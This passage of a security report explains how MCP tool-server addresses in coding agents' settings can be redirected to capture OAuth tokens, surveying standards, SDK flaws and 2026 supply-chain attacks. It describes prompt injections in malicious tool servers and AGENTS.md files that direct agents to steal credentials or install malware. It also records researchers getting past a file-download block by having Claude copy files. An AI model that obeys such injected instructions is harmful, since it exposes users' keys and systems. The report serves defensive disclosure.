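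### Can the agent notice that the metadata is for another server?

The tool server's metadata document includes a `resource` field, which holds the server's address. Under RFC 9728, the agent must compare this value with the address it used and reject the document if they differ. The rule is meant to protect against a malicious server that publishes metadata in another server's name.

The rule stops the simplest kind of proxy, which forwards everything unchanged. The tracker's genuine document gives `mcp.tracker.example`, but the agent contacted `proxy.example`, so a strict agent should end the login. The attacker can get past the check by changing the address in the document to `proxy.example`, so that it matches the one the agent contacted.

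That change can still cause the attacker trouble later. The agent must tell the login service which tool server the token is for, and it now gives the proxy's address, which the tracker's login service is unlikely to recognise. An agent that skips the comparison and copies the value from the document would instead request a token for `mcp.tracker.example` and send it to the proxy, which would then hold a token that the real server accepts.

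*Update to OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata Resource Identifier Validation* (McGuinness and Parecki, 2026) proposes a looser comparison of resource identifiers. The host and port would still have to match, but the path in the metadata document could cover a group of addresses on that host. This would make discovery easier for services with many addresses, though it wouldn't help a proxy on a different host.

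### What happens if the proxy names the genuine login service?

The attacker's simplest option is not to interfere with the login. The proxy's metadata lists `proxy.example` as the tool server and `login.tracker.example` as the login service. The agent gets the login details directly from the genuine service, opens its real login page and exchanges the code at its real token endpoint. The attacker doesn't see Maren's password, the code or the verifier. But the agent then repeats its original request to `proxy.example` with the new access token in the header.

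*OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) describes the same sequence for a client that discovers a malicious server at runtime. Here an edited settings file leads the agent to the server instead, but the messages that follow are the same.

The outcome depends on the resource parameter, which now contains the proxy's address. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), designed it against a server that receives a token legitimately and then uses it at another service. The proxy is in just this position, so the parameter addresses the right attacker. The login service can respond to the unfamiliar address in several ways:

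| What the login service does with `proxy.example` | What the attacker receives | Does the tracker's tool server accept the token? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the address | Nothing, because the login fails | There is no token to accept |
| Issues a token restricted to `proxy.example` | A token for the wrong audience | Only if the server fails to check the audience |
| Ignores the address and issues its usual token for the tracker | A token for the right audience | Yes, even if the server checks |
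| Ignores the address and issues a token without an audience | A token that any trusting service might accept | Only if the server fails to check |

Ideally, the login service rejects the token request with the standard's `invalid_target` error. If it instead restricts the token to the proxy's address, a tool server that checks the audience rejects both the attacker's requests and those the proxy forwards for Maren. Her integration then stops working, which gives her a reason to investigate.

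If the login service ignores the parameter and issues its usual token for the tracker, the audience check can't help. The tool server would receive a valid token issued for it, and nothing in the token would show that the agent had sent it somewhere else first. This may be common, since a company whose login service supports only one tool server has had little reason to implement the parameter.

MCP requires a tool server to confirm that each token is meant for it, so the server should reject a token that has no audience. But if the server's login service never sets an audience, strictly enforcing this rule would reject the server's own users, unless the server has another way to verify their tokens.

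Under RFC 8707, a login service "SHOULD" restrict a token to the requested address. In these standards, "SHOULD" is weaker than "MUST", so the service has some discretion. The agent can't tell whether the service restricted the token, because the agent isn't meant to read it and the response doesn't have to name the token's audience (the server it is for). McGuinness and Hanson propose that the response name the audience, so that the agent can discard a token for the wrong server.

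Maren is unlikely to notice either. The login service could show her the address in the resource parameter, but McGuinness and Hanson warn that some services don't display it prominently. The host name on the consent page doesn't help. Her own agent receives the code, so the page shows localhost, as it would in a legitimate login.

An optional check in RFC 9728 could expose the proxy before the login begins. A login service may publish a list of the tool servers it works with, and the agent can check whether the tool server's address is on it. The attacker can't add `proxy.example` to the genuine service's list. But McGuinness and Hanson argue that such lists don't scale to services with many separate addresses, and an agent can't treat a missing list as a sign of an attack while publishing one is optional.

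These checks are weaker when several customers share a host. Suppose the tracker's tool server is on a hosting platform that tells its customers apart only by the last part of the URL. An attacker with an account there could change that part of Maren's entry and leave the host name and certificate the same. Campbell and colleagues therefore recommend including the customer's part of the URL in the resource parameter, so that a token for one customer's server doesn't work at another's.

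The token Mitiga captured worked at Atlassian, but the result doesn't show which of these protections failed. Claude Code may have requested a token for Atlassian's real address, Atlassian's login service may have ignored the proxy's address, or Atlassian's tool server may have accepted a token meant for another audience.

### Tool servers that didn't check the audience

MCP's official TypeScript software development kit (SDK) lacked a built-in audience check until October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-SDK*, describes five security advisories for the SDK, published on 20 October. One, CVE-2026-111771, concerns login systems that issue tokens for several services. A tool server built with the SDK would accept a valid token for any of those services unless its developer had added the check.

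The flaw has a medium severity rating. It affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the older package and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer server package. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 fix it.

Updating alone doesn't protect a server, because the new check is off by default. The developer must set `expectedResource` to the server's own address and change the token-verification code to return each token's audience. With only the first change, the server rejects every request. On an older version, the developer can protect the server by adding code that rejects any token whose audience doesn't include that server.

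When the address has been changed, this flaw matters if the login service restricts the token to `proxy.example`. A correct tool server would reject that token, but one built with the SDK and no extra check might accept it. Fixing the flaw makes no difference if the login service ignores the resource parameter and issues a token for the tracker.

Another of the five advisories, CVE-2026-111769, affects clients. If a server redirected a request to another domain, the SDK could forward custom headers containing API keys. With some types of redirect, it could also forward the body of an OAuth request, including a refresh token and client secret. A client could therefore have the right address in its settings and still send credentials to the wrong host. Updating the SDK is enough to fix this flaw, because the new version follows redirects only within the same origin (the same scheme, host and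 port).

### What if the agent accepts altered login details?

An attacker who also interferes with the login can obtain the authorization code. The agent uses the login service's metadata to find where to send the code, and it gets the location of that metadata from the tool server. A proxy in the tool server's place can therefore try to direct the agent to false metadata, which usually lists the genuine login page with a token endpoint that the attacker controls. Maren logs in on the real page, and her agent then sends the code and the PKCE verifier to the attacker.

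With the code and the verifier, the attacker can request tokens from the genuine token endpoint and may receive both an access token and a refresh token, which the agent would otherwise have kept private. The attacker may also be able to get around the audience restriction. If the false details send Maren's browser to the attacker's page first, that page can replace the proxy's address in the resource parameter with the tracker's before redirecting her to the genuine login. The login service would then receive a normal request for a token for the tracker.

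The IETF guide does not cover attackers who fully control the token endpoint, because clients can avoid wrong endpoints by using the login service's metadata. This works if the client knows which login service to ask. MCP agents usually learn which one to use from the tool server, so a change to the tool server's address undermines this protection.

Two rules in the July 2026 revision of MCP limit the attack, and each covers a different form of it.

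In one form, the false document names `login.tracker.example` as its issuer, although the agent fetched it from the attacker's address. An agent that compares this issuer with the one it used to find the document will reject the document. The comparison was already required before the July revision, which restated the requirement. If the agent skips it, the later issuer check won't detect the attack, because the agent will have recorded the genuine issuer from the false document and the genuine service will return the same value. The Model Context Protocol authorization page warns that the later check gives no protection if the recorded issuer came from an unvalidated source.

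In the other form, the attacker uses their own issuer, such as `login.proxy.example`, so the issuer in the document matches the document's address. The genuine service then returns the code with `login.tracker.example` as the issuer. The agent detects the mismatch and must not send the code anywhere.

The issuer check works only if the genuine service includes its issuer in the response. The attacker's document can say that the service doesn't send one, and if none arrives, the agent goes ahead. If one arrives, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the agent to check it, whatever the document says. According to the MCP proposal for the rule, services that don't advertise support are unaffected. Existing logins therefore keep working, but without this protection.

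The July revision also tied an agent's registration to the login service that issued it. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client must save its registration credentials under the issuer's name, must not use them at another login service, and must register again if the login service changes. These rules prevent a client from sending a long-lived client secret to a false login service. They do less for an agent like Maren's, which is a public client and has no real secret to protect.

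### The Python SDK flaw of September 2026

Some versions of MCP's official Python SDK didn't always check the login details that a tool server supplied, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). A malicious server could name its own login service, or name the real one but have the credentials sent elsewhere. An application built on the SDK would then send the attacker its client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier.

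Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, completed the full exchange in a test and obtained a valid token from the real login service after the user approved the login on the genuine page. felixbillieres describes the same weakness in an MCP SDK, where the login page belongs to a real provider such as Google or GitHub but the attacker controls the token endpoint.

The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10 for applications that log in without a person present, and 6.5 where someone has to start the login. It does not affect tool servers built with the SDK or clients that connect only to local servers over standard input and output.

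In the fixed versions, the client works out which login service it expects before it fetches any details, and rejects details that name a different one. For the two supported login methods that don't involve a person, the developer must also add an `issuer=` setting that names the right service. Without it, the application still follows the tool server's instructions. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides such warnings by default. Developers also need to clear saved client registrations once after the update, because older ones aren't tied to a login service. If an application may already have contacted a malicious server, its owner should replace the client secret and revoke the application's tokens.

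With the `issuer=` setting, the application doesn't have to rely on the tool server to identify the login service. This stops a proxy that names a false login service, but not one that names the genuine service and waits for the token. The setting also has to be stored where the attacker can't edit it, or the attacker could change it along with the address.

The only workaround on affected versions was to avoid untrusted tool servers. This doesn't help if the address in a configuration entry has changed, because the user believes the entry still points to a server they trust. A given coding agent did not necessarily have the same weakness, since it may use another SDK or its own login code.

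### Can a proxy pass every check?

A more elaborate proxy could pass every check the agent makes. The attacker would run a complete login service at `login.proxy.example` and register it with the tracker's real login service as an ordinary program. When Maren's agent starts a login, the attacker's service sends her browser to the real login page. The attacker receives the resulting code and exchanges it for a token. The attacker's service then issues its own token to the agent, which uses it with the proxy.

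Here the agent deals only with the attacker's login service, so the metadata, issuer and audience all match. The genuine service receives a normal access request from a registered program. Jones and colleagues warn of this kind of attack, in which someone sits between a client and a valid login service without either detecting it.

The consent page is the main remaining protection. It would show the host that receives the code, which would be the attacker's host instead of localhost. A careful user might notice this, but many legitimate tool servers also log in to another service on the user's behalf, so an unfamiliar host may not look suspicious. The page would also show the name of the attacker's program, but an attacker who can choose that name would choose a familiar one.

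A login service can make this attack harder by restricting which programs may register. The Model Context Protocol security page allows services to accept programs only from domains they trust, but doesn't require it.

### Does a saved token follow the server's name or its address?

None of these login checks help if the agent already has a token and sends it to the new address. Suppose an agent saves Maren's token under the name `tracker`. After the address changes, the agent looks up `tracker` and sends the saved token to the proxy with its first request, so Maren sees no login page. The tracker's tool server accepts the token from the attacker because the login service issued it for that server in a legitimate login.

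An agent that saves tokens by address, as Claude Code does, finds nothing for `proxy.example` and has to start a new login.

Saving tokens only under the login service's name would not stop an agent from sending them to a proxy. MCP requires agents to keep separate tokens for each login service, but a proxy can name the genuine service as its own. An agent that looked for any token from `login.tracker.example` would find Maren's and might send it to the proxy. The agent would even comply with MCP's rule that it may send a tool server only tokens from that server's login service, since the proxy names the same one.

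McGuinness and Parecki suggest that clients label each saved token with both the login service and the tool server's address, and reuse it only on the same host and port. This would stop clients from sending a saved token to the proxy, but it is optional guidance in a draft.

Fixed access tokens that a user pastes into the settings have no such protection, because they are in the same entry as the address. If an attacker changes only the address, the agent sends the token to the proxy without a login or any OAuth checks.

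### How well do real tool servers follow the rules?

Many of these outcomes depend on how carefully operators set up their servers, and the available measurements are discouraging. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find possible tool servers, then contacted each candidate to confirm that it supported MCP. They found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys.

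Servers without authentication may pose less risk than their share suggests. Most of the ones the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and appeared to hold no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers then tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself automatically, affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers reported the problems they confirmed and obtained nine CVE identifiers, the standard labels for known vulnerabilities.

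These 119 servers are about 5% of the 2,428 that used OAuth, and they aren't a random sample. The researchers selected servers that supported dynamic registration, so the 96.6% figure doesn't apply to servers without it. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected than the rest. The paper treats the November 2025 revision of MCP as the current one, so the results can't show whether the July 2026 rules have helped.

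The registration flaws may matter for the proxy with its own login service, because an attacker must first register a program with the genuine service. The study also found that 81 of the 119 servers send users to another service for authorization, so their users may be accustomed to approving access for an intermediary.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the user's device, browser and tool server are uncompromised, and that the attacker works from outside by sending requests to public servers or luring users to malicious links. An attacker who can edit Maren's settings already has access that this model rules out, so the study doesn't measure how well these servers would withstand a changed address.

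## How do third-party packages change these files?

A third-party package's code runs under the developer's own account, so it can change an agent's settings without exploiting a flaw in the agent. In real attacks, packages have added tool servers and start-up commands to agents' settings, and a few have changed the address of the AI model. Mitiga's demonstration is the only publicly known case of a package redirecting an OAuth-backed tool server to capture its tokens.

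### When does a package's code run?

An npm package's `package.json` file can list commands for npm to run during installation. The package's dependencies can list commands too, so a developer who installs it could run a script from a package they have never heard of.

A single line added to a package can change these files. On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). This version included a new line that made npm install OpenClaw, another AI agent, alongside Cline. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the security company Endor Labs considered the impact low, but a command in the same place could have edited `~/.claude.json`.

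*Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reports that npm stopped running install scripts by default on 8 July 2026, but attackers still use them. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release on 8 October of the software kit for Tensorlake, a cloud platform for AI agents. Its script collected credentials, including the configuration files of several AI tools. The script ran before installation, so developers didn't have to import or use the kit to be affected. Such a script presumably works only if the developer has allowed it or uses an older version of npm or another package manager that still runs scripts.

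Code can also run when a program imports the package. JavaScript executes a file's top-level statements when it loads the file, so a malicious package can act the first time Maren runs her tests, even if npm has blocked its install script. A package that provides a command can run malicious code when she uses that command. For example, `codexui-android`, a web interface for Codex with more than 29,000 weekly downloads, read the Codex login tokens when a developer started it and sent them to the attacker, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads*. The package had been harmless for about a month, and its public source on GitHub never contained the malicious code.

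Editor extensions require even less action from the developer, because the editor loads them automatically. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension with more than 2.2 million installations. The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that it fetched and ran its payload within seconds of a developer opening any workspace. The payload collected Claude Code's configuration along with other secrets. The exposure lasted 11 minutes, and the maintainers said it had compromised a few users.

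A tool server can itself be malware. The security company Apiiro found two such servers on GitHub, both presented as tools for checking a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) explains that users followed the instructions to add these servers to their agents' settings, and that the malware started as soon as the agent launched the server. Asking users to approve each tool call would not have helped, because the malware didn't need a tool call to run.

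### What can the code write without administrator rights?

A third-party package's code can write almost anywhere in the developer's home directory. This includes the files where Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep server addresses, the shell's start-up files, and the list of SSH keys accepted for remote login to the account. It normally can't start system services or change settings that administrators control.

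Cursor's marketplace served a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor said no more than 5,000 users were affected.

*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) describes how the code worked. Hall runs Phorion, the macOS security company that discovered the attack. The attacker put extra code at the start of the extension's main file, so it ran as soon as the editor loaded that file, before the extension's normal start-up routine. The code added the attacker's key to the user's list of accepted SSH keys, which takes no administrator rights, and opened a connection to the attacker's server through which the attacker could reach the machine.

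To survive a restart, the malware created a start-up entry on Macs and a scheduled job on Linux. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that on Windows, it tried to create a scheduled task and used the Startup folder if that failed. The malware also sent the attacker information about the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials.

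The attacker could log in only if the machine's SSH service was running, and turning that service on normally takes administrator rights. On Macs, the malware usually skipped turning it on because it checked whether the service was off without those rights and got an error. Hall warns that the backdoor would still work on a Mac where SSH was already on or where the user later enabled it.

Reports disagree about where the extension came from. Help Net Security says Phorion found it on Open VSX, a separate marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation, but Hall and Cursor both name Cursor's own marketplace. Hall describes a compromise of the official extension, but Cursor says it has no evidence that the official distribution was affected, and says Anthropic did not develop the malicious version. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that Microsoft analysed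 the code and knew of no malicious copies on its own marketplace or npm. According to Mynavi News, Cursor's notice lists two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313.

No changes to an agent's settings were reported, although the extension could have edited `~/.claude.json` as easily as it edited the list of SSH keys. The incident shows that attackers can get code capable of such edits onto thousands of developers' machines, but it provides no evidence that they have used such code to redirect a tool server.

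### What have attackers changed in agents' settings?

The table lists the known changes to agents' settings in these attacks and several others from 2026.

| Case | Change to an agent's settings | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | None reported | Installed another AI agent |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Added a tool server | Stole credentials and spread through npm and GitHub |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma | Added start-up commands | Stole credentials and spread through npm |
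| `heibai` | Redirected the model's address | Stole phone numbers and passwords |
| `anthropic-setup` | Redirected the model's address | Captured prompts and API keys |
| `codexui-android` | None reported | Stole Codex login tokens |
| Nx Console | None reported | Stole credentials and Claude Code's configuration |
| Tensorlake | None reported | Stole credentials and AI tools' configuration |
| Claude Code extension | None reported | Installed an SSH backdoor |
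| Fake cryptocurrency tool servers | The user added the server | Installed malware that steals data |

### SANDWORM_MODE added a tool server

In February 2026, the security company Socket found at least 19 malicious npm packages from one campaign, which it named SANDWORM_MODE. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) lists them. Several had names that a developer might type by mistake, such as `claud-code` and `suport-color`. Four more packages by the same publishers contained no malicious code, perhaps because the attackers were saving them for later.

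The malware's McpInject module installed a malicious tool server and registered it in the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and the VS Code extension Continue. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm*, the malware put the server's program in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and generated a random name for it. Someone checking the settings would therefore have to notice the extra entry without knowing its name.

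The server offered three tools that looked harmless, but each contained a prompt injection, which is text written for an AI model to treat as instructions. The injected instructions were for the agent to read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and npm login, and to save copies in a local folder for the malware to send later. The malware could have read these files itself, since it ran under the same account. Using the agent may have been a way to avoid attention from security software, since coding agents routinely read files.

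This attack didn't change the user's existing server entries. If Maren had installed one of the packages, her tracker entry would still have had the right address, and her agent would have kept sending its access token only to the real tool server. But a program that can add an entry to the list can also change one. To redirect her tracker, the attacker would have needed a different edit and a working proxy, but no further permission.

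The malware stole some credentials at once but waited 48 to 96 hours before registering the server, which would have made the change hard to connect to the installation. A developer who checked her settings right after installing the package, or a company that tested it for an hour in an isolated environment, would not have seen the new server.

Endor Labs analysed the campaign separately and also found that the malware registered a tool server in coding assistants. It reports that npm no longer offers any of the known packages. That prevents new installations, but it doesn't remove the server from the settings of a machine that already has it.

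### Miasma added start-up commands

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that steal developers' package-publishing credentials and use them to release malicious versions of the developers' packages. The first appeared in September 2025. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes a new wave that began on 11 May 2026 in TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, and soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. The worm added session-start hooks to Claude Code and automatic tasks to VS Code, and both remain after the developer uninstalls the package.

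Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* explains that when Claude Code starts a session, the hook runs a script that downloads Bun, a program for running JavaScript. The script uses Bun to search more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths for credentials. It sends the results to a server disguised as one that collects performance data, and nothing appears in the terminal.

The worm's source code was public by 12 May, which made it easier for others to produce variants such as Miasma. According to Tenable, both Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma search the whole home directory for known agents' settings files, so moving the files to another folder within it may not protect them.

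Estimates of the Miasma worm's reach differ because they count different things. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven configuration files that Miasma used to start the same program, across Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* lists 13 coding tools whose settings the worm tries to change, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cline, but the list doesn't prove that it succeeds in each one.

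Yassin and Rapoport present the use of agent and editor settings as a shift that came less than a month after npm turned off install scripts. But the hooks Akamai describes were already in use in May, so npm's change can't be the original reason for them. That change may have made them more valuable, because a hook in a cloned repository can run without any package installation.

Mitiga's demonstration used the same kind of hook to rewrite a server's address. The worm had the access to do the same, but it used the hook to collect credentials directly. Collecting them directly suits a worm, which has to find publishing credentials quickly on many different machines.

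The worm also makes cleanup riskier. Akamai found that it leaves a background program running with a stolen token, and the program deletes everything in the victim's home directory if someone revokes the token. The Tensorlake malware had a similar feature, according to Mishcon de Reya.

### Some packages redirected the model's address

The closest real cases to Mitiga's attack involved changing the address the agent uses to reach its AI model. Claude Code normally sends prompts to Anthropic's servers, but a setting called `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` can replace that address. Companies use it legitimately to route requests through their own proxies.

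OSV's *MAL-2026-12510* (2026), an August 2026 entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, recorded an npm package called `anthropic-setup`. Its stated purpose was to help users set up their Anthropic API key. When a user ran it with the key, it wrote the key and an attacker's address to `~/.claude/settings.json`. From then on, the genuine Claude Code program sent every prompt, together with the key, to the attacker.

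Xygeni's *FauxCode* describes an earlier case, from April 2026. A package called `heibai` contained a modified copy of Claude Code that asked users for their phone number and password and sent both to the attacker. It also put a false model address in `~/.claude/settings.json` and in the shell's start-up files. Claude Code would still use the false address even if the user later reinstalled the genuine version.

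Xygeni links `heibai` to another group of Claude Code copies that could pass model traffic through a proxy and install a certificate that let the proxy's operator read encrypted traffic. The evidence that these copies intercepted traffic is weaker, because Xygeni gives no example of an intercepted request and says the proxy code does nothing unless someone changes the default address, which is Anthropic's.

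Attackers already intercept agents' traffic by editing an address, as `anthropic-setup` and `heibai` show. This is easier than redirecting an OAuth-backed tool server, because the agent sends an API key to the new address without a login.

### Has a real attack redirected an OAuth-backed tool server?

As of early December 2026, no third-party package was publicly known to have changed the address of an existing tool server. SANDWORM_MODE came closest, but it added an entry to the server list and left the others unchanged. Other packages changed the model's address instead. When malware took tokens or configuration files, it generally copied them from the disk.

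This is only moderate evidence that nobody has done it. Researchers have found several address changes in agents' settings, so they would probably recognise one that affected a tool server. But victims may not notice a good proxy, and many malicious packages get only a short database entry or a line in a news report. For example, The Hacker News lists five npm packages with a hidden program that "backdoors Claude Code sessions" to steal credentials, but doesn't explain how.

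Attackers may have had little need for the technique. The Codex tokens that `codexui-android` copied included a refresh token that, according to the researcher who found the package, doesn't expire. An attacker who can copy a token like that gains nothing by waiting for the agent to send a short-lived one.

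## Can a code repository or a text file cause the same change?

Both can. A repository can carry settings that a coding agent applies when the developer opens the folder, and a text file can contain instructions that lead the agent to edit its own settings. Neither route has to start with a malicious package. However, most published tests either added a tool server that runs a command or redirected the agent's connection to its AI model. Few changed the address of a remote tool server.

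An agent's model connection and its tool-server connections use different addresses and credentials. Claude Code sends the conversation to Anthropic with the user's Anthropic login token or API key, and sends requests to the issue tracker with the tracker's access token. Changing `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` redirects the conversation but does not change the tracker's address, so a result about one connection doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

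### What did Check Point find in 2025?

Researchers at the security company Check Point reported four flaws in how agents handled a repository's settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three in Claude Code, and Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* describes one in Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed them all.

| Flaw | What a repository could do | Reported | Fixed |
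|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks | Run a command after an unclear trust prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-61260 (Codex) | Run a tool server's command at start-up | 7 August 2025 | 20 August 2025, in version 0.23.0 |
| CVE-2025-59536 (Claude Code) | Approve its own tool servers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 (Claude Code) | Redirect model traffic and expose the API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

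At the time, Claude Code's trust dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission". When Donenfeld and Vanunu accepted it, a hook ran immediately. They had expected another prompt first, since Claude Code asks before it runs an ordinary shell command. Anthropic made the warning clearer, but a trusted repository's hooks still run automatically.

The new dialog also warned about commands in `.mcp.json`, the project-level list of tool servers. But the repository's own `.claude/settings.json` could approve those servers, and Claude Code then started them before the user could read the dialog (CVE-2025-59536). Since the fix, Claude Code starts project servers only after the user approves.

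CVE-2026-21852 let a repository redirect Claude Code's connection to its model. Claude Code sent requests to the model before the user had answered the trust dialog, and every request contained the full API key. If a repository set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to an attacker's server, the attacker received the key as soon as the developer started Claude Code there. The key could also expose colleagues' files, because all the keys in an Anthropic workspace give access to the same stored files. The service blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by having Claude make a copy. Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user accepts the dialog.

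The Codex flaw involved `CODEX_HOME`, the variable that tells Codex where to find its user-level configuration. A repository's `.env` file could point this variable at a folder inside the repository. Codex then treated the configuration file in that folder as the user's own and ran its tool-server commands without asking. Check Point tested only commands, but a remote server's address in the same file would presumably have taken effect too. Since version 0.23.0, an `.env` file can't redirect `CODEX_HOME` to a project folder.

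### What can a repository do once the developer trusts it?

These fixes made the agents wait for the developer's consent, but trusting a folder once can still let a repository start programs. Datadog Security Labs tested Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on a Mac. Once the developer had trusted the folder, Codex started the local tool servers listed in the project's configuration, and Claude Code ran a program from the repository before the developer's first prompt.

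Adversa AI, a security company, found that once a user pressed Enter at the trust dialog, a repository could approve and start its own tool server. This worked in all four command-line agents it tested, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. Automated builds show no dialog, so a pull request can start a server without anyone pressing Enter.

A repository alone can also make the change that Mitiga demonstrated if the developer accepts the trust dialog herself. The repository's hook then doesn't need an install script to mark the folder as trusted.

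A repository can also redirect a server without editing anything in the home directory, because Claude Code gives project entries precedence over user-level entries with the same name. Suppose Maren has a user-level entry called `tracker` and opens a repository whose `.mcp.json` has an entry with the same name but a different address. Once she or the repository's settings approve the project entry, it overrides hers while she works there. She should then have to log in again, as with any changed address.

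The trust dialog may not stop many developers. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, says in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that everyone accepts it because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project. Attackers can also mislead users about what an approval prompt will allow.

### Why do approvals outlast what the user approved?

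Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI record that a user trusted a folder, but they don't check whether its settings have changed since. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes tests of all three. Mindgard reported the results to the tools' makers in February 2026. The makers regard the behaviour as intended.

Suppose Maren trusts her team's repository in January, when its settings are harmless. In July, someone changes the settings through an ordinary commit. Maren pulls the latest code and opens her agent, which loads the new settings without asking again. Her January approval therefore also covers changes made by a contractor who joined in July or by a stranger using a colleague's stolen GitHub token.

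Mindgard demonstrated this by changing the command that starts a local tool server. In Claude Code, it found nine other routes through Git-tracked files. Some ran commands, while others exposed data or injected instructions. Gemini CLI shows the project's tool servers in its first trust dialog, but it doesn't show later changes to them. According to Mindgard, Codex computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to withdraw trust when the configuration changes.

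For Codex, Mindgard also lists the model provider among the settings that a trusted project could influence. According to OpenAI's current documentation, a trusted project cannot change the model provider but can still supply tool-server addresses, so a later commit could change which tool server Codex connects to but not where it sends model requests.

Belt's *MCP Config Swap* provides the most direct evidence of how Claude Code handles a changed server URL. Belt, a security tester, found that when a user approves a server from `.mcp.json`, Claude Code saves only the server's name. At the next start, it compares the name with its list of approved names and checks nothing else. Someone could therefore change the URL under an approved name, and Claude Code would not ask the user to approve the server again.

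Belt confirmed the behaviour in versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63. The test replaced a local server's command, so the conclusion about URLs is based on the program's code, which compares only names. Belt writes in the text that the first approval prompt shows the full configuration, but indicates in a table that it doesn't show the URL. If the table is right, a user could approve a remote server without ever seeing its address.

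If a user has chosen to approve all of a project's servers, an attacker can even add a server under a new name, and Claude Code will accept it without a prompt.

The change can come from a pull request that hasn't been merged. Kev Breen's report for Immersive Labs, *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (6 August 2026), describes a maintainer who trusted their own repository months ago and now wants to review a stranger's pull request. When the maintainer switches to the pull request's branch and opens Claude Code, it reads the branch's `.mcp.json` and runs the command in it. This happens before the maintainer types anything, even if nobody has logged in to Claude.

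Breen tested this with a copy of Bootstrap, a popular web-design toolkit, and a server named after a common testing tool. Breen saw no separate prompt for the new server, although Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code asks before it uses a server from `.mcp.json`. This could be because all project servers had been approved earlier, or because the branch's own settings approved the new one. Anthropic confirmed to Breen that trust in a folder covers anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches.

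Breen's test also used a local server. Immersive Labs explains that Claude Code contacts a remote server's URL at the start of the session to request its list of tools. A changed address would therefore take effect then, but the attacker would have to wait for a login before receiving a token.

Cursor and VS Code ask the user to approve a tool server again when its configuration changes. Cursor used to tie approval to the server's name, as Claude Code does, but Check Point reported this as a flaw (CVE-2025-54136) and Cursor fixed it within 13 days. However, VS Code's general folder trust, like Claude Code's, covers later changes to the folder.

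### Can a text file make an agent change its own settings?

Coding agents read instruction files from the folder where they start. Codex and Cursor use the common format, `AGENTS.md`, while Claude Code has its own version, `CLAUDE.md`. These files normally explain how to run a project's tests or which tools to use, and the agent is meant to follow them. If an attacker writes the file, the agent may make the harmful change itself.

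Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a real attempt. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped a customer's agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The instruction came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how it got there.

A web page could have put it there, because browsers can save a file without a click, under a name the page chooses. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and received a harmless `AGENTS.md`. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking but show a download notification, while Brave asks first. The demonstration shows that this route is possible, but not that the attacker used it against this customer.

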